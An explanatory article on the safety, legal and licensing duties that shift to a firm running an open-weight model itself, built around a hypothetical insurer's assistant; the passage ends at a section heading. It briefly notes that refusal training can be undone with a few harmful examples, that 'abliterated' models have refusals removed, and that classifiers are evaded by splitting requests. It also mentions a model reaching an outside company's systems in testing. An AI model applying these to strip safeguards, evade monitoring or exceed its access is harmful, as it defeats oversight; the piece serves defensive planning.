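# Running an open-weight model yourself: the safety work that passes from vendor to deployer

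## What a vendor's service does that a downloaded model does not

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The weights are billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what the model writes in reply to a given text. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are open-weight families. Most versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed, so customers send text to the company's servers and receive text back without getting a copy of the model. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, likens this to renting a car without access to its engine. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source" because most developers who release weights do not release the training data or the full training method.

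A model's vendor is the organisation that trained and released it, and the vendor often sells access to it as a hosted service. A deployer is an organisation that runs the model and offers it to users. A deployer is self-hosting when it runs the weights on infrastructure it controls. It always runs a particular checkpoint, which is one saved and released version of the weights.

A vendor that hosts a model may filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, cap their usage, look for misuse, close accounts, replace the model when someone finds a weakness in it, and respond when a customer reports a fault. A downloaded model comes with whatever safe behavior the vendor trained into its weights. The deployer has to decide which of the other protections it needs, and then build or buy them.

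### One request through an insurer's assistant

A hypothetical insurer runs a customer assistant that handles 100,000 requests a day. The assistant answers from internal documents and can look up claims. A customer logs in and asks whether her home policy covers a burst pipe and what has happened to the claim she filed last week.

The insurer's own application receives the message first and identifies the customer from the login. The model has this information only if the application writes it into the input. The application then searches the policy booklets and claims guidance for passages about burst pipes and places them in the model's input so that it can answer from them, a step called retrieval. The weights hold nothing reliable about this insurer's policies, so without retrieval the model would answer from general knowledge about insurance and would sometimes be wrong about the customer's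 cover.

Next the application combines its standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the customer's question into one text and sends it to an inference server, the program that loads a checkpoint into the memory of graphics processors and generates the answer a piece at a time. Common examples are vLLM, Ollama and llama.cpp. For the question about the claim, the model runs twice. It first writes a structured request for a claims lookup. The application carries out the lookup and adds the result to the input, and the model then writes the reply that the customer sees.

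The insurer can also place a guard model along this route, which is a separate model that classifies text against a safety policy. It can check the question before the main model sees it, the retrieved passages, or the finished answer. OpenAI publishes one called gpt-oss-safeguard. The deployer supplies a written policy and the text to classify, and the guard model returns a verdict and, optionally, its reasoning. Checking every question and answer would add 200,000 classifications a day to the work of generating 100,000 answers.

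Of everything in this chain, the download supplies only the checkpoint that the inference server loads.

### Three places to run the same weights

The insurer could buy access from the vendor, if the vendor sells it, or buy access to the same weights from a third-party host, typically a cloud company that runs many vendors' models. It could also run the inference server itself, in its own machine room or on rented machines it controls. In all three cases the insurer writes the application, the retrieval step and the claims lookup. The cases differ in who operates the inference server, and so in who can see the traffic and act on it.

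Anthropic recently found accounts using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported them, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system that Anthropic oversees. A vendor cannot monitor a model this way when it runs on somebody else's hardware. OpenAI says it neither receives nor processes the data that deployers send to self-hosted copies of its open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, unless they choose to share it.

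Third-party hosts fall between a vendor's service and a downloaded model, and they vary in how much safety work they do. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that Microsoft scans some prominent models in its hosted catalogue for malware, backdoors and tampering. Before adding DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, Microsoft also ran safety evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Microsoft adds that no scan can detect every malicious action, and it tells customers to decide for themselves whether to trust a model's provider, as they would with any third-party software library. All of these checks happen before the model enters the catalogue, so the insurer can learn little from them about who monitors its 100,000 daily requests afterwards.

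An insurer that uses the vendor's hosted service still has some protective work to do, and self-hosting adds to it. The people typing questions are the insurer's customers, not the vendor's. If all their requests arrive under one account, the vendor cannot easily single out one abusive policyholder. It can suspend the account, but that would take the assistant offline for everybody. The vendor also does not know which customer may see which claim.

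### Who supplies which protection

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, has published a catalogue of the protections its members use or research, sorted into five groups. Capability limitation is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, mainly by filtering the training data. Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse inappropriate requests. Detection and intervention covers classifiers on inputs and outputs, and the responses to what they find, such as blocking an answer, ending a session or passing the case to a human reviewer. Access control governs who may use the model and which resources the model itself may use. Supporting ecosystem covers sharing information with others and setting up channels for reports and early warnings.

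The table below sorts the protections around the insurer's assistant by those groups and gives the party that would normally supply each one.

| Protection | Mitigation group | Vendor's hosted service | Same weights at a third-party host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Capability limitation | Vendor, in the weights | Vendor, in the weights | Vendor, in the weights |
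| Refusal training | Behavioural alignment | Vendor, in the weights | Vendor, if the host serves the original checkpoint | Vendor, if the copy is unaltered |
| Input and output filters | Detection and intervention | Vendor, often | Host if it offers them, otherwise deployer | Deployer |
| Account checks | Access control | Vendor checks the deployer; deployer checks its customers | Host checks the deployer; deployer checks its customers | Deployer |
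| Rate limits | Access control | Vendor per account; deployer per customer | Host per account; deployer per customer | Deployer |
| Limits on tools and data | Access control | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Misuse monitoring | Detection and intervention | Vendor, with deployer | Host if the contract provides for it, otherwise deployer | Deployer |
| Bans | Detection and intervention | Vendor bans accounts; deployer bans customers | Host bans accounts; deployer bans customers | Deployer |
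| Updates | None | Vendor, on its own schedule | Host chooses which checkpoints to serve | Deployer fetches, tests and installs |
| Incident handling | Partly supporting ecosystem | Vendor for the service; deployer for the application | Host for the service; deployer for the application | Deployer |
| Technical support | None | Vendor | Host | Community forums and issue trackers |

The catalogue supplied the rows on filtered training data and on limits on tools and data, which a list of familiar vendor services would miss. Limits on tools and data matter a great deal to the insurer because the assistant can reach the claims system. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of limiting database access by user authorisation, and the deployer does this work in every column. The catalogue does not, however, list updates and support as separate groups, since it is about reducing severe harm rather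 than keeping a service running.

The middle column is the least certain because hosts differ, so a deployer should check the contract to confirm each "host" entry. Human review of flagged traffic is one example. The Frontier Model Forum reports that authorised Microsoft employees assess content that automated classifiers have flagged in the Azure OpenAI Service, where Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. An insurer that rents an open-weight model from Microsoft should not assume that the same people will read its flagged conversations.

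OpenAI's support page for gpt-oss closely matches the right-hand column. The models went through extensive safety training, so refusal training comes with the download. OpenAI does not serve them through its API or ChatGPT, so its API rate limits do not apply. It offers no debugging or hands-on help for self-hosted or third-party-hosted copies, and sends deployers to the Hugging Face community pages, to GitHub for bugs in its own reference code, and to the makers of vLLM or Ollama for faults in those programs. OpenAI still provides a form for reporting content that breaks its policies and a guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard. The guard model is only a component, so the insurer has to write the policy, find the hardware (the larger version fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory) and decide what happens when the model finds a violation.

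Refusal training is the main protection that survives the download, but its quality varies from vendor to vendor. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight models and their regulation, finds significant disparities in safety practice between developers and no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. Refusal training is also shallow. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods change surface behaviour but leave the underlying capabilities in place, and further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can rapidly undo it. Some people remove a model's refusals on purpose and publish the result, which is known as an "abliterated" model. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models under that search term on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. The insurer has no reason to want such a model, so it has to know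 which copy it downloaded.

A vendor's updates can help its customers or make work for them. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion piece in favour of open weights, points out that a downloaded checkpoint stays the same until the business decides to change it, whereas a vendor can alter a hosted model and force its customers to repeat their tests. This stability is a real advantage for an insurer that has tested its assistant on hundreds of real policy questions, but it also leaves the model's weaknesses in place. A vendor that learns of a new way around its safeguards can change a filter for every customer that same afternoon. An insurer that hosts its own model has to hear about the problem, work out whether it applies, and make a change itself.

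Misuse monitoring is probably the hardest to reproduce. A vendor sees many customers' traffic and can use what it learns from an attack on one to protect the others, while the insurer sees only its own traffic. This is a handicap because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, attackers can evade a classifier by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Monitoring also needs logs and people. If the insurer's filters flag one conversation in a thousand, someone has to read 100 conversations a day, which takes five hours at three minutes each. The logs also contain customers' claims, so a firm that chose self-hosting for privacy may have to keep a searchable record of the conversations it wanted to protect.

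Many hosted services also come with a contractual indemnity, a promise by the provider to bear certain losses. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for enterprises, warns that self-hosted deployments may have none.

### The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on this division of work. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced it on Microsoft's security blog on 16 October as a white paper offering enterprises a shared taxonomy, evaluations and controls. The two companies plan to address the systems and applications around a model in later papers, so this first one mostly does not cover the insurer's retrieval and claims lookup.

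The paper holds that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA hold that risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, and that open and closed models can share many underlying risks. They differ in who provides the controls. Closed models frequently come with guardrails and monitoring from the provider, while open ones often arrive as files with neither. Because whoever holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, the paper concludes that provider-run safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable".

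The guidance groups 30 specific risk types into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias. For the insurer, a cybersecurity failure might be an outsider using the assistant to get into the claims system, and a data protection failure might be one customer reading another's claim. Abusive text in an answer would be a content failure. If a customer cancelled a repair because the assistant was confidently wrong about her cover, that would be a failure of human and AI interaction. Consistently worse answers for people who write in imperfect English would fall under bias.

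This suits an ordinary firm better than the Forum's catalogue, which was written with weapons of mass destruction, severe cyberattacks and dangerously autonomous AI in mind. An insurer's assistant could in principle help someone with one of those, but it is far more likely to leak details of a customer's claim. The companies keep the taxonomy on GitHub, where anyone can propose revisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* calls it the Enterprise Model Risk Management Taxonomy and reports that it already feeds into a public safety index of open and proprietary models. The article also reports that NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a suite of testing tools, on 1 December.

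Both companies profit when firms adopt open models, so it is convenient for them to say that openness alone does not determine risk. NVIDIA sells the processors that run the models and expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Microsoft rents out computing power and hosts open models in its catalogue. Both signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July that urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and had more than 270 signatories by early August.

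The claim still holds up reasonably well for a deployer. If the insurer runs the same checkpoint with equally good filters, account checks and limits on the claims lookup, its customers would probably be no worse off than on a hosted service. The claim is weaker for society at large. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says that people can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and that these models can allow harmful capabilities to spread rapidly and irreversibly. The insurer's precautions don't affect what other people do with their own copies. The signatories of the July letter also argue that openness improves safeguards over time because more people can look for flaws. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it sells closed models, replied that the opposite seemed at least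 as likely to him. The insurer does not need to settle this dispute, which remains open.

The sentence about enforceability deserves more trust because it runs against the companies' interest. The July letter likewise concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model the safeguards are gone and "effectively meaningless". He is right about a person who holds the weights and wants the safeguards gone. But the insurer's customers reach the model only through the insurer's application, so the insurer can filter, limit and ban much as a vendor can with its own users. The word "universally" in the sentence about enforceability is therefore important, because the insurer can enforce safeguards on its own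 copy even though the vendor can no longer enforce them on every copy.

### Why ordinary firms now face the question

Self-hosting used to be done mostly by researchers and technology companies with their own machine-learning teams. Large consumer businesses now use open-weight models in their daily operations. SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed running production workloads on Chinese open-weight models, and that these models are 60 to 90 percent cheaper than the American alternatives. The companies may run those workloads on their own machines or through a third-party host, so this is stronger evidence of demand for open weights than of self-hosting.

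Download counts suggest wide interest, but they have a similar limitation. The newsletter siliconsandstudio, in *tech extra the model you downloaded*, reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face over a year and American models 36.5 percent, but cautions that downloads are not deployments. It is much less clear how many firms self-host, and how many of those run any filter. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, says that organisations adopt open-weight models for lower costs, data privacy and greater control, and that many leave the accompanying risks unaddressed. This is one security writer's judgement, not a count, but it is what one would expect from the table, where most of the work moves to deployers who may never have done it before.

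Running a model yourself can give you control over its safeguards. When Hugging Face suffered a break-in in July 2026, it tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their guardrails blocked the work. It then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse and contain the intrusion, according to SAN. An insurer could face a milder version of this problem if a vendor's filter blocked a customer's description of an assault or a house fire. If the insurer ran the model on its own infrastructure, it could adjust the filter, but it would also be accountable for the change.

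The price gap between models is a poor guide to total cost. OpenAI says self-hosting may be cheaper in some cases, but its own paid API may be more efficient once a firm counts hosting, maintenance and upgrades. OpenAI has an interest in selling that API, but the costs it lists are real. The insurer would also have to pay for hardware to run the guard model, staff time to read flagged conversations, and someone on call at night to respond when the assistant starts giving out the wrong claims.

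## Who is responsible in law, under licences and by contract

When the insurer hosts the model itself, it can do most of the protective work. Being able to build a check is different from having a duty to build it, and neither determines who pays when the check is missing. The vendor may be the only party able to filter the training data and still owe the insurer's customers nothing, while the insurer may owe compensation for a fault it could not have found. Arguments about open weights often confuse these questions, so it helps to work through a single case.

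Suppose an insurer builds its own customer assistant and runs an unaltered open-weight model on its own machines, with no check on answers before they reach customers. A customer reports a burst pipe above her kitchen and asks what to do before the assessor comes. The assistant retrieves a leaflet telling customers to leave all damage undisturbed for inspection, which the insurer withdrew two years ago but never deleted. It advises her to touch nothing, so she leaves the water running. That evening the ceiling collapses, breaking her arm and ruining the kitchen.

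### Three positions, tested on the fallen ceiling

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay by the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. A model developer controls training, testing and release. A repository such as Hugging Face controls what it shows about a file's origin and which security checks it runs. A product builder controls the data and tools the system can reach and which actions need a person's approval, and users answer for deliberate misuse. The essay's model is Drupal itself, which does not answer for a fraudulent website that somebody builds with its code but does answer for how it handles a reported security hole.

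On this view the insurer is responsible for the broken arm, because it chose the documents, left the old leaflet among them and decided that nobody would review safety advice. The vendor would share the blame if it had known of a relevant weakness and not disclosed it. It is less clear what counts as control. The insurer can replace or retrain its copy of the model, but it cannot find the flaw by reading the model's billions of numbers. The dri.es essay requires "meaningful" control and looks for who could still have changed the outcome. This test helps, but two judges could apply it to the same facts and disagree.

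A second position focuses on the decision to release. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports Dario Amodei's argument that increasingly capable open models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. *Beyond the Binary* would make openness depend on demonstrated safety for the same reason. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply the argument in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which says developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could get from it through further training. The model therefore counts as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models and so has its own reasons to want release to remain possible.

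This position offers little to the customer with the broken arm. The leaflet would still have existed if the vendor had kept the weights private, and a hosted model that read it would probably have given the same advice. The release decision would matter if a flaw in the model had contributed, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. The argument is much stronger if a fraudster downloads the same checkpoint, strips out its refusals and uses it to write convincing letters to the insurer's customers. The insurer has no meaningful control over that, and the vendor's last good chance to prevent it was when it decided whether to release the weights.

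The two positions differ mainly over how much evidence to require before an irreversible release. The dri.es essay accepts that release could be the last moment of meaningful control over a model that made catastrophic harm much easier. It would let a government block such a release, given clear evidence that the model would have this effect and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Its author had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that any open-weight model had reached that level. *Beyond the Binary* in effect replies that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse is no evidence of safety, and that a developer may discover a dangerous threshold only after crossing it. Axios observes that a company's business model helps predict which side it takes.

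The third position divides the duties among everyone involved, from training data to user. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, written by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang after a workshop with GitHub in April 2024, lists 15 measures to prevent, detect or respond to harm. It proposes which actors should carry them out, including model providers, the "adapters" who fine-tune a model, hosting services and application developers. Under this proposal, the model provider has primary responsibility for filtering training data, with support from the adapter. The provider also has primary responsibility for safety testing, with support from both the adapter and the application developer. The provider and the application developer share responsibility for disclosing that content comes from an AI.

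A self-hosting insurer has several of these roles. It is an application developer, it runs the model as a hosting service would, and it becomes an adapter if it fine-tunes the model. Partnership on AI notes that one actor working at several layers may be responsible for many forms of governance, which applies to the insurer. But shared duties are easy to leave undone. The vendor may assume that whoever builds an assistant will test it on their own documents, while the insurer assumes that a model with extensive safety training will already tell people to turn off the water. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility can end up "falling through the cracks". Their list is also only advice, so an injured customer cannot sue under it.

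Partnership on AI's distinction between product safety and public safety explains much of the disagreement. Product safety concerns harm to users from careless design and use, while public safety concerns deliberate misuse by people who may have removed the safeguards. The fallen ceiling is a product-safety case and the fraudster is a public-safety case. In product-safety cases, assigning responsibility according to control gives the insurer the most usable answer. Most of the law below follows that principle, with some exceptions that could surprise a firm.

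### The insurer's role under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems and providers from deployers. The checkpoint is a general-purpose AI model, and the assistant the insurer builds around it is an AI system. The provider of a system develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Under the Act, a deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work, which is narrower than the word's everyday meaning.

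Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company that develops a model and first makes it available in the EU is the model's provider, even if it uploads the files to somebody else's repository. Under the same guidelines, a company that integrates the model into a system and puts that system into service may be the system's provider. The insurer is probably both provider and deployer of its system, because it built the assistant itself and offers it under its own name. If it bought a finished assistant and used it under the software company's name, it would probably be only a deployer.

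Self-hosting makes little difference to who counts as the provider. An insurer that built the same assistant on a vendor's hosted model would also be the system's provider.

There is one exception for firms that download a model from outside the EU. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, for example in the licence, the European Commission (2025) treats a firm that puts a system containing the model into service there as the provider of both the system and the model. The firm would then have to provide documentation for a model it did not train.

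An open licence can also reduce how much documentation the insurer can demand from the vendor. A model provider must normally give system builders documentation about the model. The Act waives this duty for models under a free and open-source licence, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. To qualify for the waiver, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the vendor must not charge for it. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research use or that require a separate licence above some number of users, but it accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights.

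### When fine-tuning makes the insurer a model provider

Fine-tuning a model usually doesn't make a firm a model provider. The European Commission regards a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

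By a rough estimate, the insurer's fine-tuning falls far below the limit. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. If the insurer retrains all the parameters, the parameter count is the same as in the original training, so only the amounts of text matter. Suppose the vendor trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and the insurer fine-tunes it once through 50 million tokens of old customer conversations. The limit is then 5 trillion tokens, 100,000 times the amount the insurer uses.

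Some vendors do not publish their training compute. If the insurer cannot find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². A firm that exceeds the applicable threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, unless the original model carried systemic risk. In that case, the firm takes on the heavier duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

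The test measures effort better than danger, since undoing a model's refusal training takes negligible compute. Someone who removes a checkpoint's refusals and republishes it would fall far below the one-third threshold, though one could argue that the change in systemic risk is still significant. The guidelines describe the criterion as mainly forward-looking, since few modifications meet it today. They are the Commission's reading of the Act, and courts are free to read it differently.

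If the insurer stays below the threshold, it still has its duties as provider of the assistant, and the fine-tuned model may no longer be safe.

### Dates for high-risk systems and for transparency

The Act's heaviest duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

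An assistant that explains home cover and reports a claim's status is probably outside the high-risk group. The list includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, so if a product team later used the same checkpoint for life-insurance pricing, the insurer would have a high-risk system. The classification depends on the system's purpose, so the insurer needs a record of what it approved the assistant to do.

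Other duties were not postponed. Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems, though the European Union no longer expects them to ensure any particular level. People must be told when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Systems that generate text, images or audio must mark their output in a form that machines can detect. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to add the marking, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

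The marking duty is hard to meet for text. Partnership on AI wrote in 2024 that no robust method existed for marking text from open or closed models, and that users of an open model could avoid a watermark by running the model without the code that adds it. The insurer's customers cannot do that, because the insurer runs the inference server. Only the insurer can add the mark, and as the system's provider it has the duty under the Act to do so.

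### The ban on intimate imagery and child abuse material

From 2 December 2026, the AI Act prohibits certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. According to Mayer Brown (2026), nobody may place a system on the EU market for the purpose of creating such content, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, and no deployer may use a system for that purpose.

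The middle part matters most for the insurer, though it would hardly apply to an assistant that writes only text. Suppose the insurer adds an open-weight image model so that customers can crop and brighten photographs of damage, some of which will show people. If customers could predictably and repeatedly get the tool to make someone in a photograph appear undressed, the insurer would need measures that reliably prevent it and would have to correct misuse that it saw or heard about.

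The recitals to the European Union regulation, which explain the rules and guide their interpretation, give examples of suitable measures:

- data cleaning and refusal training
- safe prompt design and controls on output
- guardrails on prompts while the system runs
- classifiers and filters for content
- restrictions on use, detection of abuse, and a way for people to report content and have someone act on it

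The insurer would have to supply nearly all of these itself, apart from the first item, so this is one of the few places where EU law comes close to naming service-level safeguards. The list is illustrative, and measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". That phrase probably helps vendors of open weights, since retraining a model to remove its refusals looks like a significant modification. It helps the insurer less, because its customers would attack the tool with ordinary requests.

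Deployers have a narrower duty than providers. A firm does not break the ban by using someone else's poorly protected system for a lawful purpose, or if its system produces such an image by accident. A self-hosting firm that has built its own system cannot rely on this narrower duty alone, because it is also a provider. It will remain unclear for a while how much protection is enough. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans. Breaches of the Act's prohibitions carry its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

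### Who pays the customer

The AI Act sets duties and fines, but it does not compensate the woman under the ceiling. In the EU, she would seek compensation under product liability, contract or negligence law.

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Compensation covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. It would cover the injury to her arm and the damage to her kitchen, but not the financial loss from a repair she cancelled because the assistant misread her policy. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability in its terms and conditions.

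The directive might not cover the assistant. The insurer could argue that it supplies insurance, and that a mistaken answer is information rather than a defective product. If a court disagreed, the insurer would be the obvious defendant because it made the finished system. The vendor could also be liable if its model were a defective component, but the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion would normally cover a hobbyist's fine-tuned model, but might not cover weights that a large vendor releases to sell its cloud services.

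Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the defendant does not comply. An insurer that cannot say which checkpoint, instructions and leaflet produced the answer would be at a disadvantage.

A Canadian case from 2024 dealt with bad advice that caused only financial loss. Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay less than a thousand dollars. The decision isn't binding in Europe, but an insurer that blamed its downloaded model would be making much the same argument.

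### United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, and many duties in American law fall on whoever offers a service to the public. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, for example, applies to the operator of a companion chatbot, meaning whoever makes available a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, must keep a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, and has further duties towards users it knows are children. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

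This law treats open and closed models alike, whoever trained them. It exempts chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, so it probably doesn't cover the insurer's assistant. A health insurer might lose the exemption if it gave its assistant a name and a personality and invited lonely customers to chat with it every evening, even if it ran the same checkpoint.

The federal government's voluntary safety review of advanced models apparently excludes open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that many American companies use, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. This is an opinion piece about a secretive programme, so the claim should be treated with some caution. If it is right, the insurer should not assume that any American authority has looked at its checkpoint.

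MacCarthy thinks the exclusion is a mistake. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached an outside company's systems during testing, and Meta plans to release the weights of version 1.2. He sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the newer version from the same tests. He answers the objection that anyone can strip an open model's safeguards by saying that people can do similar things to closed models. This reply is weak because stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model is usually far easier. A better reply is that the insurer does not want to remove the safeguards, so it could learn something useful about the copy it runs from a review of the model as released.

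He also argues that a ban on a dangerous open model could be enforced, because most companies get weights through repositories and cloud providers that American law can reach. He concedes that enforcing it at facilities abroad would need international cooperation, particularly with China. This bears on the second condition in the dri.es essay, that blocking a release must actually reduce the danger, because a ban would probably keep a model away from insurers more effectively than from a determined attacker.

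### What the licences require and promise

A licence can limit what the insurer does with a model and specify who bears a loss. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, both standard software licences. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 4, released the same year.

| Model and licence | Limits on use | Filters required | Warranty | Indemnity |
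|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, Apache 2.0 | None in the licence; a short usage policy requires users to obey the law | None | None | None from OpenAI; a firm that redistributes the model with its own warranty must protect the contributors |
| DeepSeek R1, MIT | None, but copies must keep the licence notice | None | None | None in either direction |
| Llama 4, community licence | A list of prohibited uses; a separate licence for the very largest companies; no rights for companies based in the EU | None | None | The user protects Meta against third-party claims arising from its use |

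None of the three licences requires the insurer to run a filter or promises that the model is fit for any purpose. If the insurer pays the customer for her kitchen, the licences give it no right to recover part of the cost from anyone else. The Llama 4 licence also includes an indemnity for Meta, so if the customer sued Meta as well, Meta could ask the insurer to cover the claim.

The territorial term in Llama 4's licence applies to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and the released Llama 4 models are multimodal. An insurer based in the EU would therefore have no licence to run them. If it ran them anyway, it might also count as the model's provider under the Commission's rule on excluded territories. This is open to dispute because Meta's terms still allow people in the EU to use products that others have built with the model. Llama 4 also appears not to qualify for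 the Act's open-source exemption, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence.

A vendor could enforce use restrictions against the insurer without much trouble, because the insurer has a registered address, assets and a regulator. Critics often dismiss these restrictions as unenforceable. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade, and Tse and colleagues warn that restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions. These are good reasons not to count on licences to stop criminals. However, a restriction missing from a modified copy may still apply if the uploader simply dropped it. Some smaller versions of DeepSeek R1, for example, build on Llama models and carry Llama's terms.

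The insurer may lose less than it expects by giving up the indemnity that comes with many hosted services. These indemnities mostly cover copyright claims over a model's output, and some, including Microsoft's, require the customer to keep the vendor's filters on. They would rarely cover a physical injury such as a broken arm. The insurer would do better to negotiate terms for such losses with whoever it hires to build or host the assistant, and to check that its own liability insurance covers advice from an AI system.

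### Duties, holders and records

The table applies to the insurer described here, which trades in the EU and perhaps in California. National law and insurance regulation would add further requirements.

| Duty | Holder | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Establish who is provider and deployer under the AI Act | Insurer | A dated note of who built the assistant, whose name it carries and what it is for |
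| Document the model, keep a copyright policy and summarise the training content | Vendor, with less documentation if the licence is open-source; insurer if it changes the model substantially or the vendor excluded the EU | The licence and model documentation as downloaded; the compute and data used in any fine-tuning |
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI, and mark generated output | Insurer, as provider of the system | Copies of the notice; test results for the marking |
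| Support staff AI literacy | Insurer | Training materials and attendance |
| Meet high-risk requirements | Insurer, if it moves into a listed use such as life-insurance pricing | The reasons for classing the assistant as not high-risk, reviewed at each new use |
| Prevent intimate imagery and child abuse material | Insurer, if its system generates images, video or audio | Descriptions and tests of the safeguards; reports received and corrections made |
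| Compensate for injury or property damage | Probably the insurer; possibly the vendor too | For each answer, the checkpoint, instructions and retrieved documents behind it; test results before launch |
| Meet companion-chatbot duties in California | Whoever offers the chatbot | The approved purpose; proof that the assistant stays within customer service |
| Keep to the licence | Insurer | The licence text on the day of download; the origin of any modified version |
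| Pay under an indemnity | Whoever signed it | The contract; proof that the insurer met its conditions |

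## What copying the vendor's filtering protects against, and what it misses

The insurer will probably bear the loss if a bad answer hurts someone, and the cheapest response is to copy the vendor's filtering. One objection is that this filtering is itself limited, and that anyone who wants to misuse the model can download it and run it without the filter, so a copy protects no one.

The objection does not distinguish between checkpoint-level and service-level filtering. Checkpoint-level protection comes with the downloaded model, through filtered training data and refusal training. A service-level filter is a separate program that checks conversations while the model runs, and the insurer has to build its own.

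It also matters who "no one" includes. One policyholder might type a dangerous question into the assistant, and another might have a claim on file that the assistant could reveal to somebody else. A third person, who has never dealt with the insurer, might receive a fraudulent letter that a criminal wrote with his own copy of the same model. A filter can help one of these people without helping the other two.

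### Refusal training and filtered training data

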